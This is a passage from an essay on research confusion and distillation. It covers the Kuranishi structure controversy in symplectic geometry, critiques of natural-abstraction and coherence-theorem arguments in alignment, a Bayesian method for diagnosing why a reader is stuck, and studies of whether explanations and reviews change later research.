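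Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by the renowned analyst Jean Bourgain, annotated by Tao's "much younger (and very frustrated) self". By struggling through such papers, Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually went looking for more of them.

Tao's experience may not be typical, because he became one of the best mathematicians in the world, and we don't hear from the people who gave up on Bourgain's papers. We also can't tell whether Tao would have learned the same things faster from a paper that explained Bourgain's way of thinking directly. Hard-to-follow papers can also drive people out of a field, as Thurston said his papers on foliations helped to do.

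Tao doesn't defend every kind of difficulty, either. He calls typos, awkward phrasing and disorganisation *artificial friction*, which generally shows a reader nothing about where the mathematics is hard. But he adds that even the "mistakes" in human writing can sometimes help. Experiments on hard-to-read fonts test an extreme form of this friction. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins describes one in which 41 people did better on logic problems when the font was hard to read. A later replication found no effect.

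This distinction helps show what a distiller should change. For instance, the textbooks explain genericity too late, a problem of organisation that Batzoglou could fix without pretending that genericity is simple. A distiller who also wrote "this is the step that took me a month" would add natural friction to a text that lacked it. Tao himself wants mathematicians to give more credit for exposition.

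### Writing for yourself

The sceptic's arguments are much stronger reasons for a confused reader not to publish yet than not to write. F# for Fun and Profit's *Why I won't be writing a monad tutorial* encourages its readers to write one, because explaining something improves your own understanding of it. It recommends writing plenty of practical code first, then noticing what the examples have in common, and only then writing the tutorial. Joe did all this, and his tutorial was a good record of what he had learned. It would have done no harm if he had kept it to himself.

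Each weak tutorial someone publishes is one more thing a newcomer has to get through before finding Piponi's post, and so adds to the noise that Olah and Carter count as a form of research debt. A confused reader has good reason to spend an afternoon writing notes, whatever caused the confusion. Before publishing them, though, the reader needs some evidence that other people with the right background get stuck at the same step and that the draft gets them past it.

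## The case that confusion reveals a flaw in the result

Sometimes a reader can't follow a step because the step is wrong. Olah and Carter come close to saying this in *Research Debt* when they remark that people who can't explain an idea well often don't fully understand it. But people can be right that a theorem is true even if they understand it poorly. Forcing mystified most mathematicians for decades, and hardly anyone could have explained the disc embedding theorem, yet both were sound. A bad explanation is therefore only weak evidence of a flaw. The evidence is much stronger when nobody can tell a reader exactly what the result states.

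### A definition that nobody could pin down

This happened in symplectic geometry, a field that grew out of mechanics. To predict how a planet will move, you need both its position and its momentum, and in the nineteenth century William Rowan Hamilton found equations that treat the two equally. A symplectic manifold generalises the space of possible positions and momenta, and an energy function on it determines how every point moves.

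Vladimir Arnold conjectured that any such motion must bring a certain number of points back to where they started. *Lagrangian Floer theory, from geometry to algebra and back again* (2025), a survey of the area, gives the conjecture in this form:

#Fix(φ) ≥ Σ dim Hⁱ(M; ℚ).

Here φ is the motion, M is the space, which must be compact, and #Fix(φ) is the number of points that return to their starting places. A technical condition rules out borderline cases. The sum on the right roughly counts the pieces and holes in M, and is 2 for a sphere and 4 for the surface of a doughnut. If you slide every point on the doughnut's surface the same short distance around it, no point ends up where it began, so according to the conjecture no energy function can produce that motion.

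Andreas Floer proved this for some spaces by counting the solutions of a certain differential equation. Counting only works if the solutions are separate from each other. A function whose graph crosses the x-axis three times has three zeros, but one whose graph runs along the axis for a stretch has infinitely many. Mathematicians usually deal with this by nudging the function. In the general case they couldn't nudge the whole problem at once, so they had to divide it into small overlapping regions, nudge each one, and make the nudges agree on the overlaps.

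In 1996 Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono announced a proof of the general case. For it, they introduced a device they called a Kuranishi structure. Near each solution, it replaces the original problem with a *chart*, a simpler equation with matching solutions on a finite-dimensional space. Coordinate changes translate between overlapping charts.

Few people could read the paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017), an important step relied on a brief reference to a 1986 paper, which was hard to follow for anyone who didn't already know that paper. Helmut Hofer, who works on the same foundations, recalled that some people had trouble reading the proof, and that others heard about this and decided not to try. Fukaya gave talks and wrote expository papers, but "none of it worked". Most of the field moved to problems that didn't need the method.

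In a 2009 lecture, Katrin Wehrheim challenged the field to confront errors in its foundations. Dusa McDuff, the author of two standard textbooks on the subject, was in the audience, and the two began working through the proofs together. In March 2012, Wehrheim sent a list of questions to an online group that included Fukaya and Ono. *Kuranishi atlases with trivial isotropy* (McDuff and Wehrheim, 2012) reprints the list, and much of it could have come from a confused student. One question was "What is the precise definition of a germ of coordinate change?"

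The germ of a chart or a coordinate change is its behavior very close to one point. Fukaya and Ono had treated two charts as the same germ if some smooth map turned one equation into the other near that point. This is a problem because there can be several such maps. In a toy example, the chart is a number line with the equation x² = 0, whose only solution is x = 0. Flipping the line left to right changes neither the equation nor the solution, so the flipped and unflipped coordinate changes belong to the same germ.

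The difference matters once you change the equation slightly. If it becomes x² − 0.1x = 0, the solutions are 0 and 0.1, but the flip sends them to 0 and −0.1. Two charts can then give different locations for the solutions. Changing coordinates from chart A to B and then to C must also give the same result as changing directly from A to C. McDuff and Wehrheim (2015), in *The fundamental class of smooth Kuranishi atlases with trivial isotropy*, tried to state this condition for germs. The best version they could find guaranteed a consistent choice for any three charts, but the proof needed one choice that worked for all the charts at once.

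McDuff and Wehrheim also found a topological problem. After the nudging, the solutions in the different charts have to join into a well-behaved space, and careless joining can fail to produce one. If you glue two copies of a line together everywhere except at zero, for example, you get a line with two zeros that can't be separated however far you zoom in. McDuff and Wehrheim write that this problem surprised them, because even they had hardly doubted that the joining would work. They think such oversights happen when people work out an oversimplified case in detail and leave the real one to intuition.

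### The authors' reply, and where the subject stands now

Fukaya and Ono replied, with two collaborators, in *Technical details on Kuranishi structure and virtual fundamental chain* (Fukaya, Oh and colleagues, 2012), an article of more than 200 pages with no new results. They concede that the ambiguity over germs was "indeed a mathematical error", which Fukaya had described to the online group six days after Wehrheim's questions arrived. But they add that they had already removed germs from the definition in a later book, by fixing one particular chart at each point and one coordinate change between neighbouring charts. With that definition, they argue, the original proof that suitable charts exist is correct. They had sensed that germs were dangerous when they wrote the book, but hadn't understood the problem well enough to mention it. Someone who read only the original paper could therefore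 have got stuck on an error that the book had fixed without comment.

Fukaya and colleagues considered the topological problem a technicality. They gave a much more detailed proof, which they had to correct after McDuff found an error in a draft. They also complained that McDuff and Wehrheim had published objections the group had already answered. McDuff and Wehrheim said they could imagine that the new definitions were adequate for the simplest case, but found parts of the discussion "so convoluted or inexplicit that we were unable to verify all proofs".

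Five years later, the two sides still disagreed about how serious the error had been. Fukaya told Quanta Magazine that the 1996 paper contained the usual amount of detail and that nothing was missing, which is hard to reconcile with the 2012 concession. Hofer thought the approach worked overall but had needed much more explanation. Mohammed Abouzaid, another symplectic geometer, called the error "a gap in the definition" and thought two or three rounds of good refereeing would have caught it.

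The mathematics itself is in good shape. The 2025 survey credits the general proof to Fukaya and Ono, and also to Gang Liu and Gang Tian, who used a different method. It also points readers to more modern treatments. *Reduced Gromov-Witten invariants without ghost bubble censorship* (2026) uses a definition that combines McDuff and Wehrheim's approach with Fukaya and colleagues'. *Equivariant Localization for $K(n)$-Local Gromov-Witten Invariants with Applications to Gopakumar-Vafa Invariants* (2026) uses a newer construction that covers the whole space of solutions with one chart, so no overlaps need to be reconciled. But some basic questions remain. *Categorical structures of Kuranishi spaces with $L_{\infty}[1]$-algebras* (2026) develops a new kind of chart because the usual definition of when two charts are equivalent is too restrictive.

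The confused readers of the 1990s had found a real flaw, but it was in a definition, and both the conjecture and the general approach survived. The paper was also badly explained. I think the two problems made each other worse, because so few people could follow the proof that it took sixteen years for anyone to ask its authors exactly what the definition meant.

### Two theorems that proved less than people thought

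In similar cases in alignment research, the mathematics was correct but people concluded more from it than it supported. One case concerns John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. For example, the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of trillions of molecules. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the idea that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same abstractions. If the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI would probably have many concepts that people could recognise, which might make it easier to understand and direct.

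After Wentworth publicly called for people to distil research like this, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) set out to write a distillation, *Natural Abstractions*, and ended up writing a critique as well. They separated the claim that different minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that those abstractions can be described mathematically as redundant information, which many parts of the world carry at once. Even a complete proof of the second claim would leave open whether minds learn such abstractions.

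They also wrote out formal proofs of two of Wentworth's theorems. One is the Telephone theorem, named after the children's game of whispering a message down a line. Each step in the chain can lose information about the original message but can't restore it, so after enough steps, the only information left is whatever each step passes on perfectly. In a gas, for example, the details of individual molecules soon disappear, while the total energy persists.

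The theorem doesn't show that only a small summary survives over long distances, though Wentworth had treated it as support for that idea. If every player in the game copies a million-word message perfectly, all million words reach the end, and the theorem still holds. The other theorem, a generalisation of a classical result in statistics, doesn't show this either, because it assumes that a small summary exists. Wentworth largely agreed with this criticism. He replied that he had been overexcited, that he had relied on intuitions from physics, and that the step was arguably false in general.

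Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, nobody had run a major empirical test. Much of the later work has been theoretical too. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists several new theories, including one that Lang co-wrote and one by Wentworth and David Lorell about *natural latents*. A natural latent is a quantity that accounts for everything several observations have in common, and that you can work out even if some of the observations are missing. A coin's bias is an example, because it explains why different batches of flips give similar results, and you can work it out from any large batch. The definition gives readers an explicit test for a proposed abstraction, but it doesn't establish how many everyday human concepts would pass.

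The other case is about how advanced AI systems will make decisions. An agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total value, with each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. People worried about AI have often argued that theorems show that agents that can't be described this way are liable to choose strategies that are worse than another available to them. If so, a capable AI would have a reason to start pursuing goals consistently. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. People had been making the claim for about fifteen years, and Thornley noticed that they were often "a little hazy" about which theorems they meant.

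The best-known candidate is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility description exactly when they satisfy four axioms, which Thornley lists as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem doesn't cover what happens to agents that violate the axioms, so you need a separate argument to show that they do badly.

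There is a good argument for transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with what it started with, but poorer. Completeness is harder to defend. It requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a piano and a holiday, and still has none when £10 is added to the holiday. It isn't exactly indifferent between the piano and the holiday, because then it would prefer the holiday with £10 to the piano. It might swap the holiday and £10 for the piano, then the piano for the holiday alone, and so lose £10. But Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It can follow this rule and still have no preference between the piano and the holiday.

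A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Thornley's post wrong and argued that it needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible arguments about exploitation. Others defended a looser meaning of "coherence theorem" that covers any proof that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Many theorems fit that definition. This second objection is about wording, and Thornley's main point still holds, because a theorem in the looser sense may not show that an agent must maximise expected utility.

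Other versions of the argument are more modest. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) had already defended the claim that coherence creates pressure toward goal-directed behavior, but doesn't guarantee it. Thornley's example is a problem for this version too, because an agent that can avoid bad swaps so easily has less reason to change its preferences. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) proved a result for a simplified world in which each action has one certain outcome and the agent's values concern only the final state. The theorem is precise, but it can't settle how an agent should handle risk because its world has no chance. LessWrong's reference page on the subject, *Coherence Arguments*, is still a stub that lists posts on both sides.

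### When the whole field is confused

In all these cases, somebody had a definite result that others could check. Sometimes a field has no such result, and its members lack the concepts to state the question properly. MIRI calls work on this problem *deconfusion*. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Nate Soares, 2018) describes the aim as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

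Soares's example is infinity. At 10, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but Soares was no longer confused by 20, thanks to concepts that Cantor and others had developed since then. Adding eight things to an infinite collection can leave its size unchanged, because you can still pair off the members of the old and new collections. But subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8, which is also infinitely many, leaves the numbers from 1 to 8.

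The child had a gap in their own knowledge, since a good explanation was available. A mathematician in 1700 could have read everything written about infinity and still been confused. Even a gifted distiller could not have helped, because nobody yet had the idea that needed explaining.

Soares thought that alignment was in a similar position. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, reason only about a simple artificial world, and some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real one. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require a correct theory of physics, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world without one. Soares admitted having trouble explaining even "optimization" without talking nonsense, and took this as a sign of still being confused. This applies Olah and Carter's remark to one's own understanding.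 The remark is more reliable in that case than when a reader applies it to a stranger's paper, because the person who can't explain the idea is also the one claiming to understand it.

The boundary between deconfusion and distillation isn't sharp. Soares counts the reworking of Newton's laws by Hamilton and others as deconfusion, and calls it a distillation in the same sentence. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell turned into a few lines of mathematics. Maxwell was explaining what Faraday knew, but he had to invent the language to do it.

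It is also hard to tell whether deconfusion is working. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress at the time rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations. In the same post, he announced that MIRI would no longer share most of its new research by default. This meant outsiders couldn't check whether the new concepts made sense to anyone else. That kind of check is how people eventually found the problems with germs and with the Telephone theorem.

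### Explaining something that is wrong

A distiller who treats a flawed result as a badly explained one can do harm. In 1999 McDuff published a survey based on Liu and Tian's methods, and later became uneasy about it. "I had a bad conscience about what I'd written," she told Quanta, because she knew it was somehow not completely right. When she and Wehrheim tried to repair the approach, they couldn't overcome one of its central difficulties and switched to Fukaya and Ono's. A clear survey by a leading expert gives people confidence in a method whether or not it works. Readers who no longer feel confused may also not ask the questions that would expose the problem.

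Suspecting a flaw can also do harm. Fukaya and colleagues reported that public doubts about Kuranishi structures had caused serious trouble for young mathematicians trying to publish. They argued that researchers should be free to rely on published work unless someone has shown its authors a specific gap and they have failed to address it. This rule is reasonable for using a result, but a distiller has to go further, because explaining a step requires knowing why it works.

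A distiller who can't find out can at least admit it, as Chow did about genericity in the guide to forcing, so readers who get stuck there know that he did too.

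## How to tell the three causes apart

A researcher who is stuck on a step can usually learn more about the cause by looking for a better text, asking other people or trying the step on an easy case. A personal gap, an exposition gap and a knowledge gap feel alike, but they lead to different results on these checks. A check is useful only if its result is more likely under one cause than under another.

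### Five checks

The easiest check is to look for the best existing explanation, which may not be the one everybody cites. If the researcher finds a text that makes the step clear, the gap was almost certainly personal, unless the text is clear but wrong. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the gap is not personal, because searches miss things. It also doesn't distinguish an exposition gap from a knowledge gap, since a good explanation is missing in both cases.

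Working through a small example is a better way to find a flaw. Suppose a paper states that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. A reader who can't see why might try n = 40 and get 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The claim is false, and the confusion came from a knowledge gap. An example that agrees with the claim proves much less. This formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader could try dozens of cases and still believe the claim.

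The researcher can also try to write out the missing step in full. If the argument holds up, the result is sound at that point, and the cause is a personal gap if someone has already published the step or an exposition gap if no one has. If the attempt fails, the cause is still open, but the researcher usually has a more precise question to ask. Wehrheim's question about the definition of a germ got an admission of error within six days, which a general complaint that the paper was hard to read probably wouldn't have.

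Asking peers mainly separates a personal gap from the other two causes. The peers need to know the prerequisites, or their confusion shows only that they lack them too. If most of them can explain the step, the researcher has probably missed something. If most of them are also stuck, either the explanation or the result is probably at fault, but the peers can't tell which.

Asking an expert to explain the result helps separate an exposition gap from a knowledge gap. Someone who understands a sound result can normally explain it to a prepared listener in conversation, while an expert who tries to explain a flawed step is more likely to get stuck. The conversation does little to separate an exposition gap from a personal gap, because a good tutor also helps people who simply haven't read the right book. The researcher can then ask where the explanation is written down. If the expert names a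 text and that text clears up the confusion, the gap was personal.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines the results of these checks. It multiplies the starting probability of each cause by the chance of seeing the evidence if that cause is the true one, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

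Suppose a researcher is stuck on a step in a well-known paper. Most confusion comes from not having learned the material, so the researcher initially assigns a 70% probability to a personal gap, 20% to an exposition gap and 10% to a knowledge gap. The researcher then asks four independently chosen peers, and three of them are also confused.

If the gap is personal, a good explanation exists and most prepared peers have absorbed it, so the chance that any one peer is confused is only 0.2. It is 0.7 for an exposition gap and 0.8 for a knowledge gap. There are four ways to have exactly three confused peers out of four, one for each peer who might be the exception. For a personal gap, the chance of this is

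4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0256.

The same formula gives 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.4116 for an exposition gap and 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.4096 for a knowledge gap. Next, the researcher asks an expert, who clears up the confusion in an hour. The chance of that is 0.8 if the cause is a personal gap, 0.7 if it is an exposition gap and 0.1 if it is a knowledge gap.

| | Personal gap | Exposition gap | Knowledge gap | Total |
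|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Chance that three of four peers are confused | 0.0256 | 0.4116 | 0.4096 | |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.0179 | 0.0823 | 0.0410 | 0.1412 |
| **Probability after asking the peers** | **13%** | **58%** | **29%** | |
| Chance that the expert clears it up | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.102 | 0.408 | 0.029 | 0.539 |
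| **Probability after asking the expert** | **19%** | **76%** | **5%** | |

Three confused peers are about 16 times as likely with an exposition gap as with a personal gap (0.4116 ÷ 0.0256), but almost equally likely with an exposition gap and a knowledge gap. The expert's success is seven times as likely with an exposition gap as with a knowledge gap (0.7 ÷ 0.1). It is slightly more likely still with a personal gap, so the probability of a personal gap goes back up from 13% to 19% at the end. If the expert had failed, a knowledge gap would have become the most likely cause, at 57%.

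The answer also depends on the starting probabilities. A beginner might reasonably start at 95% for a personal gap, 4% for an exposition gap and 1% for a knowledge gap. If three peers were also confused, the probability of a personal gap would fall to 54%, so the beginner should probably still try another textbook before writing one.

### How the checks go wrong

The calculation assumes that the peers' chance of being confused depends on the cause. If the researcher finds the four peers by looking for people who have complained about the paper, they will all be confused whatever the cause. Their confusion is then no evidence about the cause, and the probabilities stay at 70%, 20% and 10%. A forum thread full of people who agree that a result is baffling has the same problem, because the people who understood it had little reason to join in.

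Peers who learned from the same bad source cause a similar problem. If all four took the same poor course, each might have a 0.7 chance of being confused even though an excellent textbook exists. Three confused peers would then be as likely with a personal gap as with an exposition gap, and the probabilities would again stay at about 70%, 20% and 10%. The remedy is to ask people who trained in different places, and to ask each of them before they hear the others' answers.

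Experts can be persuasive without being right. Armstrong (1980) describes a hoax in which an actor, introduced as "Dr. Fox" with an impressive fictitious biography, lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The lecture consisted of double talk, false logic and contradictory statements. He gave it three times, to a total of 55 social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators, who found it clear and stimulating. None realised that it was nonsense. A researcher with the right background would have had a better chance of noticing, but a real expert also has advantages that the actor lacked, including a sincere belief in the explanation.

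Suppose the expert in the worked example is so persuasive that the chance of clearing up the confusion is 0.7 even when the result is flawed. The probability of a knowledge gap then stays at 28% after the conversation instead of falling to 5%. The researcher's feeling that everything now makes sense is therefore a poor measure of whether the expert succeeded. A better test is whether the researcher can later write out the step alone, or apply it to an example the expert didn't choose. Dr. Fox's audience would have failed this test, because nobody could have used his lecture to analyse a game.

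### Why silence is weak evidence of understanding

A lack of complaints about an explanation is not a good reason to skip these checks, because confused people may stay quiet. Miller and McFarland (1991), in *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, describe a professor who pauses during a complex lecture to ask for questions. Many of the students are lost, but nobody raises a hand because nobody wants to look foolish. Each student sees that the others seem calm and concludes that everyone else understands. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, when the members of a group systematically misjudge what the others think or feel.

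The two psychologists had tested the idea in experiments published in 1987. They gave students an unintelligible text and the option of asking the experimenter for help. Students who faced this choice individually didn't ask, but overestimated how many others would. In another experiment, students faced the same choice in groups. As *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts, confused participants admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them from asking, but thought the others had kept quiet because they understood the text.

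The students' mistake makes some sense given their other beliefs. In a separate experiment, people rated themselves as having more of the traits that hold people back socially, such as shyness, than the average person. If you think other people are bolder than you, you will expect them to speak up when they are lost, and you will take their silence as a sign that they understand. People also tend to overestimate how clearly their feelings show, so a confused student may think their own confusion is obvious while everyone else looks composed.

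The inference from silence depends heavily on this belief about boldness. Suppose all 20 people in a seminar are confused. If each has a 50% chance of asking a question, the chance that nobody does is about one in a million, so silence would be excellent evidence that at least some people understood. If each has only a 2% chance, the chance of silence is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Silence is certain if everyone understands and has nothing else to ask, so it is only 1.5 times as likely then as when everyone is confused.

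Real students seem to be closer to the timid end. In *Call on me!*, Nadile, Alfonso and colleagues (2021) surveyed 417 undergraduates about science classes with at least 100 students. Almost half (48%) said they never asked a question in front of the class during a semester. Of the 361 who rarely or never asked, 62% said they were discouraged by the worry that others would judge them. Of the 376 who found other students' questions helpful, 96% said this was partly because they sometimes had the same question. More than half of those who rarely or never asked also said they kept quiet because they could ask another student or look up the answer. A quiet student may therefore be about to understand the lecture without having understood it yet.

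Lecturers and authors may not realise how few confused people will come forward. Bohns and Flynn (2010), in *Why Didn't You Just Ask?*, asked people whose role was to help students how many would approach them during a semester. Peer advisers on a business degree predicted 12.6 on average, but only 7.6 students came. Teaching assistants predicted 17.8 and got 14.7. In a follow-up experiment, 232 people were assigned to imagine either needing help or being the potential helper. The helpers thought the person in need was more likely to ask, and would feel less uncomfortable asking, than those who imagined needing help did. An author who receives two questions about a paper could easily make the same mistake and conclude that nearly everyone understood it.

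*A century of pluralistic ignorance* also describes a version of the problem in large groups, whose members can't all observe one another. They judge the group by its most visible members, who may be unrepresentative. This seems to describe a research field better than the silent classroom does. Researchers mostly read alone, and they see their colleagues mainly through papers that cite the result with apparent confidence. People who gave up on the result rarely publish anything about it, so the citations come mostly from people who understand it, think they do, or can use it without understanding it.

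Philosophers disagree about whether the silent student is being irrational. One view is that the student can reasonably believe the others understand, having seen many calm classmates and only one case of hidden confusion, their own. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* argues against this. The student's own silence is misleading, and the student has no good evidence of being more easily embarrassed than anyone else. The others' silence may well be misleading too, so the student should suspend judgement about whether they understand. The paper makes an exception for a student whose lecturer has said, falsely but with apparent sincerity, that previous classes all found the material easy, because that student has a good reason for their false belief. A paper that calls a difficult step "clear" or "well known" may have the same effect on its readers.

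Suspending judgement is good advice in a classroom, where the student has to decide on the spot whether to raise a hand. A researcher with more time can find out what the others understand.

### Getting people to reveal their confusion

Anonymous questions remove most of the risk of embarrassment. In *Exploring medical student learning in the large group teaching environment*, medical students said they often lacked the confidence to speak up in front of their year group because they feared getting an answer wrong. One said that "you get more participation" with an anonymous app. In the Mississippi Free Press's *Silence Can Look Like Understanding Even When It Isn't*, a teacher describes asking students to respond by phone or laptop before they know how anyone else has answered. These classroom impressions don't show how much anonymity helps.

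The teacher's method also suits the peer check very well, because it gives the calculation a count out of a known number of people, and nobody can copy anyone else's answer. Before discussing a paper, members of a reading group could each write down the first line they couldn't justify. If seven out of ten people name the same line, there is probably something wrong with it. If those seven all name different lines, it is more likely that each is missing a different piece of background.

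Another method is to watch someone from the intended audience read a draft while thinking aloud, and note where they slow down, go back or guess wrongly about what comes next. This can reveal confusion that the reader doesn't ask about or even notice, whereas an anonymous poll would miss readers who wrongly believe they have understood.

It is hard for the author to keep quiet while someone reads the draft, but the next reader won't have anything the author explains aloud. Once the reader has finished, the author can try to explain the step where the reader got stuck. If a few spoken sentences solve the problem, the author should add them to the draft. If the author can't explain the step, the trouble may be in the result. Each new version needs a new reader, because someone who has read the old one already knows where the argument is going.

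Watching readers takes too long to cover a whole field, and people in AI safety have tried something quicker. In June 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong opened a thread on the dangers of advanced AI that allowed all dumb questions, and others later ran a series of similar threads that welcomed basic questions. People can post under a pseudonym, and the invitation directly addresses the fear of looking stupid. This is sensible, because Bohns and Flynn found that people in a position to help tend to encourage requests by stressing how useful the help is, and may neglect the discomfort of asking for it.

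The replies in such a thread can help show which kind of gap caused each question. If someone answers with a link and the questioner is satisfied, the gap was personal. If several knowledgeable people write long answers from scratch and none of them can point to an existing one, there is probably an exposition gap. If their answers contradict one another, the field may not know the answer, although some of them may just be mistaken.

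The number of questions in a thread is much less informative. People post because they have something to ask, like the peers who complained, and nobody knows how many others read the same material without difficulty. A question that comes up in many threads is a good candidate for the other checks. But an answer that stays in the comments may not help many later readers, because they would have to know that somebody had already asked.

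## Whether better explanations change what researchers do

Olah and Carter's case for distillation assumes that a better explanation changes what its readers do next. One way to test this is to write explanations of many topics, publish a random half of them, and see what happens to later research. Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran almost exactly this test in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*.

### A randomised trial on Wikipedia

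The two researchers collected topics from textbooks and course syllabuses at Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and Cambridge, and had chemistry PhD students check which ones Wikipedia lacked. Wikipedia already covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47% of the master's-level ones. PhD students then wrote 43 new articles of about 240 words each, for $100 an article, on graduate topics such as the synthesis of hydrastine, a compound found in plants. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest.

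They needed the withheld articles because they measured influence by comparing wording. They compared each article with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals from the publisher Elsevier. Some of the papers came out in the six months before the upload, and others between three and nine months after it. If v and w list how often each word appears in two texts, the texts' *cosine similarity* is

v · w ÷ (|v| |w|).

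If one text uses "acid" three times and "catalyst" four times, and another does the reverse, their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 96%. Texts with no words in common score 0%. The real calculation also gives rarer words more weight. Most chemistry papers have little to do with any given article, so the average similarity was only about 1.5%.

As chemists moved on to other subjects, their papers' similarity to the withheld Wikipedia articles fell by 0.026 percentage points, while their similarity to the published ones rose slightly. The difference of 0.033 points is about 2% of the average similarity, but most of it came from papers on closely related subjects. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. In an earlier draft, they put the effect at roughly one word in every 830 in related papers.

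The effect was largest in the papers' introductions. It was about half as large in their methods sections, where the evidence for it was weaker. This suggests that chemists used Wikipedia more to describe where their work fits than to decide which experiments to run. But researchers often settle their methods long before they publish, so a nine-month window could have missed some changes.

Similar wording doesn't show that anyone understood the chemistry better. A chemist who borrowed a phrase without understanding it would add to the measured effect, while one who came to understand a reaction and described it in their own words might not. The trial also didn't measure whether anyone worked faster. As a rough check on quality, Thompson and Hanley compared citation counts for later papers related to the published articles with those for papers related to the withheld ones, and found no difference.

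The trial also compared having an article with having none, rather than a good explanation with a bad one. The topics came from textbooks, so explanations already existed, and the new articles mostly helped people with personal gaps find one rather than filling exposition gaps. Free access can't fully explain the effect, though, because it was largest for authors in the richest fifth of countries and undetectable in the poorest two-fifths, where researchers are least likely to have journal subscriptions. People in poorer countries may use Wikipedia less, or may be unable to read the papers it points to.

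*The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2017) cites another experiment, in which academics understood scientific abstracts better in versions rewritten to be more readable. The earlier experiment gave evidence that a freely available summary changes what researchers write. Neither tested whether understanding a result better led readers to do better research with it.

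Two natural experiments come closer to measuring research output, though neither was randomised. Thompson and Hanley describe a study by Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser of a wartime programme that made German textbooks more accessible to American researchers, after which the number of new articles, books, patents and PhDs in those areas went up. The other study used a 1978 strike at The New York Times, when journalists kept writing stories about new medical papers but the newspaper didn't print them. Printing a story raised the medical paper's citations in the first year by 73%. Both results show that it matters whether information reaches people. They are weaker evidence about the effect of better explanations, because the German books were no clearer than before and a newspaper story is also publicity.

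### What happens to the papers in a review

Review articles are the standard way researchers explain other people's results to their colleagues. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) studied 5.9 million papers published between 1990 and 2016. About half a million of these had been cited in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarise a topic.

After being mentioned in a review article, the typical paper received nearly 40% fewer citations than it would have otherwise. About 30% of reviewed papers gained citations, and only about one in eight of those more than doubled their citations. These estimates allow for each paper's age, length and journal, and for how often other authors cited it alongside reviewed papers. But the experts who write reviews may choose papers that were about to lose citations anyway, for reasons these measures don't capture.

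McMahan and McFarland studied how a review changes a field by drawing networks that link two papers whenever a later paper cites both. Before a review, the papers it covers tend to form several tight clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards the clusters loosen, and more of the links run through a few central papers. These central papers are often ones that already connected two clusters. For example, a 1996 review brought together several groups who studied how geography affects insect evolution. Papers on that subject then began to cite new work on microsatellites, a kind of genetic marker.

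Young fields may consolidate like this anyway, so the researchers matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere. The comparison reduced the estimated loosening of clusters by two-thirds, from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.07, which suggests that much of the change would have happened without the review. The remaining effects are small, and since many of the matched articles were also reviews, they may come from the prestige of the journals or their authors rather than from how well the articles explain things.

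### Are lost citations a harm?

When a good review reduces research debt, the original paper may lose citations without losing influence. Suppose 50 researchers would each spend four hours reading the original paper and then cite it. Once the review appears, 30 of them spend one hour reading it and cite it instead. The original paper would lose 60% of its citations, but just as many people would know the result, and those 30 researchers would save 90 hours in total.

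The Wikipedia trial gives some support to this interpretation. Papers referenced in the published articles got 91% more citations than papers referenced in the withheld articles. (Another method, which gives less weight to a few heavily cited papers, found a much smaller difference that could be due to chance.) So a Wikipedia article seems to raise citations to its sources, while a review usually lowers them, even though both summarise a topic and point to the original work. This is probably because researchers can cite a review, but universities discourage them from citing Wikipedia, so someone who learns a result there will cite the original paper, perhaps without reading it. If so, citations depend partly on which sources researchers are expected to cite, and a change in citations is a poor measure of what people have learned.

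Reviews can still do harm. An influential review can take citations away from the people who did the work, and researchers need citations to get jobs and grants. McMahan and McFarland also argue that reviews suppress many of a field's internal disputes. In a post for the LSE Impact Blog, McMahan warns that reviews could reinforce barriers in science, such as those based on gender or race. But he finds it hard to imagine making sense of a growing literature without reviews.

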